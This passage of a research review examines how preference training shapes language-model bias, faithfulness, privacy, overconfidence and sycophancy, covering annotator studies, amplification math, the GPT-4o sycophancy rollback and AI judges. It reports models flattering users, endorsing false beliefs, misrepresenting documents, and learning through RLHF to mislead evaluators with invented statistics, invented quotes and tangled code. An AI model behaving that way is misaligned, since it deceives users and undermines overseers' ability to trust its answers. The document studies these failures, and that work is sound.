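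This also explains why toxicity rose slightly and then fell slightly. Fine-tuning taught the models to write like the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO used the contrast between preferred and rejected replies, and the rejected reply was usually worse. Better labels might have improved both stages, but giving labelers better replies to choose from would probably have improved fine-tuning more.

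The study could easily have separated the two explanations by also fine-tuning a model on the *rejected* replies. If that model had become just as biased, the text would be the main source of the bias. If it had become much more biased, the annotators' choices would have been limiting how much bias the original model learned.

### The same question on newer models

Later studies have not repeated all five tests on a recent model before and after preference training. Several have repeated parts of the design, and their results vary with the property tested.

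Bias looks much more stable when researchers measure it without yes-or-no questions. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to two versions of a sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. It follows OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the start of pretraining through fine-tuning, DPO and training on verified rewards. In the smallest model, the preference for stereotyped sentences formed within the first 7% of pretraining. The preference then stayed nearly level across the family, including through DPO.

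Individual kinds of bias shifted, but in no consistent direction. After post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions was 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 10% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 9% weaker in Llama 3.2. Differences of this size may mean little. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random starting points. The overall score on one test varied by 4 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.

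These results are compatible with the 150% rise because the two studies measured different things. A model can assign a slightly higher probability to the stereotyped sentence both before and after training, and still switch from "no" to "yes" when asked whether it agrees. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to act during pretraining to reduce bias. That follows for the word associations they measured, but the 2024 study suggests that fine-tuning can greatly change what an assistant is willing to endorse.

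Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, also found that preference training left underlying associations mostly unchanged. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B tweets in African American English or standard English and compared which personality traits and jobs the models then considered likely for the writer. In Llama 3, the overall pattern changed little under any of three training methods, including DPO. It also changed little when training ran for three passes instead of one, or when either of two other datasets replaced the Helpful and Harmless dataset. The three datasets have different labels, so this is weak evidence that labels matter little for this kind of bias, although the prompts and replies differed too. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more, but those measurements are noisy because there are few such names to test with.

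In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary assistants with versions further trained in step-by-step reasoning. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the tests came from the same collection that Li and colleagues used. The further training used imitation of written reasoning, reinforcement learning with GRPO, or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one.

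| Model | Toxicity score | Stereotyped replies | Moral judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 17.7% | 4.9% | 59.1% |
| Imitation of reasoning | 41.9% | 4.5% | 25.7% |
| GRPO | 31.4% | 14.4% | 53.3% |
| Distillation | 20.3% | 10.5% | 52.5% |

The imitation-trained models had a low moral score mostly because they declined to answer 83% of the questions. In the privacy tests, after seeing a few examples of how to refuse, the ordinary assistants revealed personal details 22% of the time, compared with 83% for the imitation-trained models and 5% for the distilled models.

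None of these changes came from preference labels, so they don't test label quality. They do show that training can damage trustworthiness without annotators, which makes it less likely that annotators' tastes fully explain the 2024 results. In the first row, the ordinary assistants gave stereotyped replies to about 5% of prompts, whereas the models in the 2024 study agreed with over 80% of the statements. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kini and colleagues had a language model judge the replies instead of counting "yes", but assistant training clearly doesn't always produce agreement on that scale.

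#### Faithful summaries

Preference training had a larger effect on whether models accurately report what a document claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, which fitted what models believe in one version and contradicted it in the other. They asked 22 models to summarize both versions and measured how much less often the summaries of the contradicting version were faithful.

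This gap grew from 4.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning to 31.2 after DPO in the open model Tülu 3 70B, from 6.3 to 26.1 in the 8-billion-parameter version, and from 5.0 to 11.3 in OLMo 3 7B. The errors also became harder to notice. When Tülu 3 70B summarized documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar topics, it reported the opposite of the source's claim without any warning in 6% of summaries before DPO and 47% after it.

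This differs from the 2024 study, where fine-tuning caused most of the loss in truthfulness. But the two tests reward different behavior. TruthfulQA rewards a preference for established facts, while a model that applies the same preference to a document, replacing a false medical claim with a true one, misrepresents what the document says. Such changes would mislead someone who needs to know what a patient reported or what a contract states.

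Zahraei and colleagues suspect that DPO's training pairs marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer. Their check only partly supports this. The Tülu 3 reward model scored the faithful summary higher in 79% of pairs on safety topics, compared with 97% on matters of opinion. The training signal was therefore weaker on safety topics, where the models failed most, but on average it still favored faithful summaries.

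### Labels made for one purpose

If general labels neglect privacy or truthfulness, developers can collect labels that target them. *Llama 2* (2023) already describes separate annotation guidelines for helpfulness and safety, with an extra label for whether an answer was safe. Chehbouni and colleagues argue for going further, because "harmless" in the Helpful and Harmless dataset covers everything from violent crime to a joke about alphabet soup, and every label counts equally. They also point out that protecting private data may take different expertise from reducing social bias.

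In one of two controlled experiments, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the Tülu 3 data with and without its safety portion. Including the safety data raised the model's average score on safety tests from 48 to 80, but it lowered the share of faithful summaries of documents on safety topics by 7.5 percentage points after DPO.

In the other experiment, they rebuilt the DPO pairs so that faithful summaries of disputed claims were preferred instead of rejected, and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Of these studies, this one comes closest to changing the labels and measuring the finished model, and the effect was large. But the new labels followed a fixed rule, so the experiment shows what consistent labels aimed at a known fault can do. More careful annotators working from general instructions might not have corrected it.

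The evidence on privacy is weaker. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) added up to 1,076 artificial pairs to 1,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. In each artificial pair, the preferred reply kept an invented identifier secret and the rejected reply revealed it. They trained two small Gemma models with DPO and measured the probability the models assigned to the hidden part of each identifier. With the fewest artificial pairs added, the 270-million-parameter model's probability for each hidden token was about 4.6 times lower than without them.

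Yang and colleagues treat the drop as a sign of weaker memorization, although the comparison model was never trained on the identifiers and so could not have memorized them. The other models were trained on these exact strings in rejected replies, which DPO is designed to make less likely. The researchers tested no new identifiers, so the models may have learned to avoid those 100 strings without learning to withhold private information in general. The researchers also did not test the situation in the 2024 study, where a user supplies a detail and then asks for it.

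Their results also show how targeted labels can crowd out others. As they added privacy pairs, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the less harmful reply fell from 46% to 43%. All the models trained for 100 steps, and privacy pairs made up more than half of the pool with the largest addition. The decline may therefore come from seeing fewer examples about harm, which longer training could fix. The larger model's accuracy did not decline steadily.

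### Expert and crowd labels

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites work in which existing reward models already judge quality better than non-experts, so that only the best human labels can still improve them. Better judgments of quality do not guarantee that the trained model will be less biased or leak less private information, so those effects would need to be tested separately.

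Jha compared expert and crowd annotators on MultiPref without training any models. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too, the experts' verdict (one answer, the other or a tie) differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time. Both groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the six models that had written the answers. This was partly because the differences largely cancelled out when averaged and partly by chance, since two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would change the ranking 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten.

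Jha conjectures that the choice of annotators matters more for reward models, because they learn from individual pairs. There is some reason to doubt this, since training also combines information from thousands of pairs, and random differences between labels mostly shrink the reward margins without changing the ranking. Expert labels would produce a noticeably different model only if experts differ consistently from the crowd, for example by penalizing confident mistakes more heavily.

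No one appears to have trained the same model separately on expert and crowd labels for the same pairs of replies, then measured its bias, truthfulness, toxicity and privacy. MultiPref already contains the labels needed for this test. Training a third model on the same pairs, with the winners picked at random, would show how much of any change comes from the text of the replies rather than from the labels.

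## Flattery and false confidence learned from annotators

Annotators' random errors mostly cancel out, but their shared biases do not. If most people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, collecting more labels strengthens the evidence in favor of agreement, and training pushes the model toward it. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

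### From a 55% leaning to a firm habit

Suppose a user states something false, and one reply agrees while the other corrects the mistake. If each annotator independently picks the agreeable reply 55% of the time, the majority of a five-person panel is wrong 59% of the time. This rises to 84% with 101 annotators, and with 1,001 the majority is almost always wrong. Larger panels would settle on the right reply if annotators picked the wrong one 45% of the time. Correcting for random errors doesn't remove the bias, because it strengthens whichever reply is ahead.

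Optimization then magnifies the split, as it did with the necklace replies. The score gap is only 0.20, but when the drift penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of agreeing are about 7 times the starting model's. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises this to about 500 million times.

| Starting model agrees with the mistake | Policy agrees, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
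| 50% | 55% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 7% | nearly 100% |

If training gets close to the ideal solution, a starting model that usually corrects the user can end up agreeing with the user most of the time, even though annotators were almost evenly split.

### How strongly annotators favor agreement

The best-known evidence that annotators have this leaning comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of the Helpful and Harmless dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices with the others held constant.

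Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply annotators preferred, though not always the top one. The effects were small, and no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful replies, and this preference conflicts with the preference for agreement only when the user is wrong.

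The 2023 analysis did not distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction for three datasets, using a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The datasets include Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website that compares models, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

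| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Helpful and Harmless, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple claim that human labels teach models to flatter.

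They do weaken the idea that all annotators want flattery, but a slight preference in the labels can still have a large effect on the policy. When two replies in the Helpful and Harmless dataset differed in agreeableness, annotators picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time, above the 55% in the earlier example. Some of the more agreeable replies were probably better in other ways too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so they could not measure how much of this preference a policy would learn.

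Sharma and colleagues also directly tested preferences between true and false replies, using prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a persuasive reply agreeing with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

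Five annotators judged each pair without being allowed to look anything up. They also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The annotators were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want agreement. Some probably believed the misconception or could not tell which reply was right. Collecting more labels from similar annotators would not fix that, but letting them use a search engine might.

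### When training amplifies the leaning

Optimizing for human preferences does not always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies became less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but this behavior became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also contribute.

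Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when the ideal policy agrees more than the starting model. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $p$ be the probability that the starting model endorses it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing replies, where $r$ is a reply's score, and $m_0$ the same average over its other replies. (The paper writes $\beta$ for the inverse of the drift penalty.) After training, the probability of agreement is

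$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. When $\beta$ is large and training changes the model only a little, this condition holds roughly when agreeing replies have the higher average score. When $\beta$ is small, the few highest-scoring replies dominate both $m_1$ and $m_0$.

Suppose that every correction scores 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth is charming and scores 1.5. Corrections score much higher on average (0.5 against 0.15). If the starting model agrees half the time, training with $\beta = 1$ lowers the agreement rate to 45%, but training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 99.95%, because the policy learns to write the charming replies. A developer who compared only average scores would expect training to make the model more honest in both cases.

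Shapira and colleagues also traced the condition to the labels. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and training is gentle, sycophancy rises when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply over the correcting one are above zero. Sycophancy can therefore fall even when annotators tend to favor the agreeing reply on most pairs. For example, if they favor it 55% of the time on nine pairs in ten, but favor an excellent correction 95% of the time on the tenth, the average is about −0.11 and training reduces sycophancy. Giving annotators a few very good corrections to choose from could therefore help more than collecting more labels on mediocre ones.

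The researchers tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an unjustified challenge. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers chose the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

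This is stronger evidence for a link between scores and behavior than for one between labels and scores, because the researchers did not train reward models on labels with different leanings. A reward model that cannot identify the correct answer to a trivia question may give a confident wrong reply a high score even if its annotators never did. On most prompts, the scores favored the correction.

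#### A penalty for agreement

If developers can detect when a reply endorses a false belief, they can subtract a penalty from its score. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the 55% example this is 0.20, the same as the score gap. With this penalty, the policy agrees as often as the starting model did, so any sycophancy that was there before training remains.

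They did not train a model with this penalty, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to choose among several replies. Building the detector is the hard part, because it has to recognize false beliefs that users only imply and distinguish a neutral reply from a soft endorsement. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

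### Wrong answers that persuade people

An annotator who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on such judgments makes wrong answers harder to recognize. They used PPO to train two open models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

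They then hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks and 10 students who could program. Each evaluator had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after PPO.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
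|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were correct barely more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations to support its answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the three to five tests evaluators typically tried. The programming reward came from automatic tests chosen to imitate how people check code, so only the reading results involve reward models trained on human judgments.

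*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the original study's code. The code truncated the passages during training, which made about 87% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received no passage, so they could score only how plausible an argument sounded. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and training did not penalize it for making things up.

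The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must explain part of the difference. They tested only this version and recruited no human evaluators.

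Wen and colleagues told critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything. This is reasonable to study, but they did not mention it in the paper and presented the setup as standard practice. They showed that a model can learn to fool people when neither it nor its reward model has the information needed to find the truth. How often this happens in ordinary RLHF is unknown, though conditions may be similar when annotators judge long reports or large programs in a few minutes.

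### Confidence without accuracy

People also tend to trust a confident answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning used much of the scale, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ratings, even for wrong answers.

Leng and colleagues gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one followed by a confidence rating of 7 to 10 and the other by a rating of 0 to 3. The copy with the high rating usually scored better, whether the answer was good or bad. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models probably extended a general preference for assertive replies. The researchers did not vary the labels, so their experiment can't show how much of that preference came from annotators.

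*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF made the internal probabilities of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a worse guide to its accuracy, but that the confidence RLHF-trained models stated in words was often more reliable than those probabilities. Their stated confidence could still be more inflated than it was before training.

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections. One trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence ratings added, so that it gives higher scores to confident versions of preferred answers and unconfident versions of rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during PPO:

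$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets an adjusted score of 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with a confidence of 0.1, so the model scores higher on this answer when it states low confidence.

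In tests of two models on six question sets, both corrections brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy than ordinary PPO did, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. On school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.4 percentage points for Llama3-8B. However, neither correction checks answers for correctness. Both assume that an answer deserves confidence if it scored highly or won its comparison. If annotators prefer an agreeable mistake, Leng and colleagues' methods would teach the model to express confidence in that mistake.

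### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this behavior clearly contradicted the company's written rules for its models, which have a section against sycophancy.

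OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

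The account gives no weights, but made-up ones show how a modest change can make a flattering reply score higher than a frank one. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply 0.5 points higher, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.1. If the model starts out writing both equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, this change in weights raises the share of flattering replies from 12% to 73%.

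The company's checks before release mostly looked good:

- Automatic tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and behavior raised no alarm, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

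OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because both it and the new reward signal measured much the same thing, which was whether users liked the replies.

The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

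OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to try some updates on volunteers first. These changes affect how the company detects a sycophantic model. In its account, OpenAI did not say whether it removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from later training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. But letting users choose a personality would not prevent flattery if many chose a flattering one.

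#### User ratings and paid annotation

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ from most of the labels in preference datasets. A user who clicks thumbs-up is the person the model has just flattered, and usually sees only one reply, so they have no franker answer to compare it with. A paid annotator normally compares two replies, often under instructions to value accuracy, and has less reason to want to be told they are right. The GPT-4o case is therefore good evidence about user ratings but much weaker evidence about paid annotation. Chandna and colleagues draw the same distinction.

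Annotators for the Helpful and Harmless dataset wrote their own requests and then judged the replies, much as users do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels lean more toward agreement when the same person writes the request and judges the reply, because annotators who share a misconception will reward replies that repeat it. This can happen even if no annotator feels flattered. Asking a second group to label the same replies would test the conjecture.

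### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

Early assistants gave in easily when users questioned their answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when asked whether it was sure. In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to endorse a doubtful claim, and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across the models.

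Sycophancy is therefore an avoidable result of current training, though some widely used models were still very sycophantic. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday conversations. The test also included older models such as GPT-4o Mini, but none as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

On average, models agreed with users 34% of the time when the message signaled that the user was closed to disagreement and 14% of the time when the user seemed open to it. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Changing the preference labels might not remove this kind of sycophancy, because it depends on what the model learns about the user after training.

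### Whether AI judges escape the problem

Replacing annotators with AI judges removes the direct influence of people's wish to be agreed with, but language models may have learned the same bias toward agreement from earlier human labels. Wu tested fifteen language models as judges on 200 pairs of replies from the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Each judge chose the reply it preferred and explained why. Wu then congratulated it on choosing the reply it had rejected and asked it to elaborate, much as in the choice-blindness experiment with people.

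Nine of the judges corrected the false account at least 98.5% of the time. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some judges apparently relied on rereading their own explanation. When Wu had the judges give a choice but no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six judges still made almost no errors.

Social pressure changed judges' choices far more often than misinformation did. In another condition, Wu acknowledged the judge's real choice, called the other reply much better and suggested that the judge reconsider. The median judge switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen judges, because a coding error had mixed the two conditions for the other two.

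Giving way to disagreement was not always a mistake, since many of these pairs have no correct answer and another person's opinion is a reason to think again. Nobody argues with a judge when it scores replies during training, either. But it may have to score conversations in which a user insists on a false claim, and a judge that defers to the user would reward the policy for deferring too. Wu did not test this case. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI judge that picked a firm winner on pairs that divide people, and other AI judges may do the same.

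Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on AI judgments. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. A language model then wrote a grading rubric for each value without any mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

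They trained a small Llama model with GRPO on each rubric, and another copy on a rubric that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The first group's rate was higher for all 20 values, and the overall gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%.

The 3-point gap is small, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. AI judges can therefore pass on a shared leaning as annotators do, but a leaning that comes from a written rubric is easier to find and change. A developer can delete the rubric's sentence about avoiding corrections and retrain, which wouldn't remove a habit shared by a thousand annotators.
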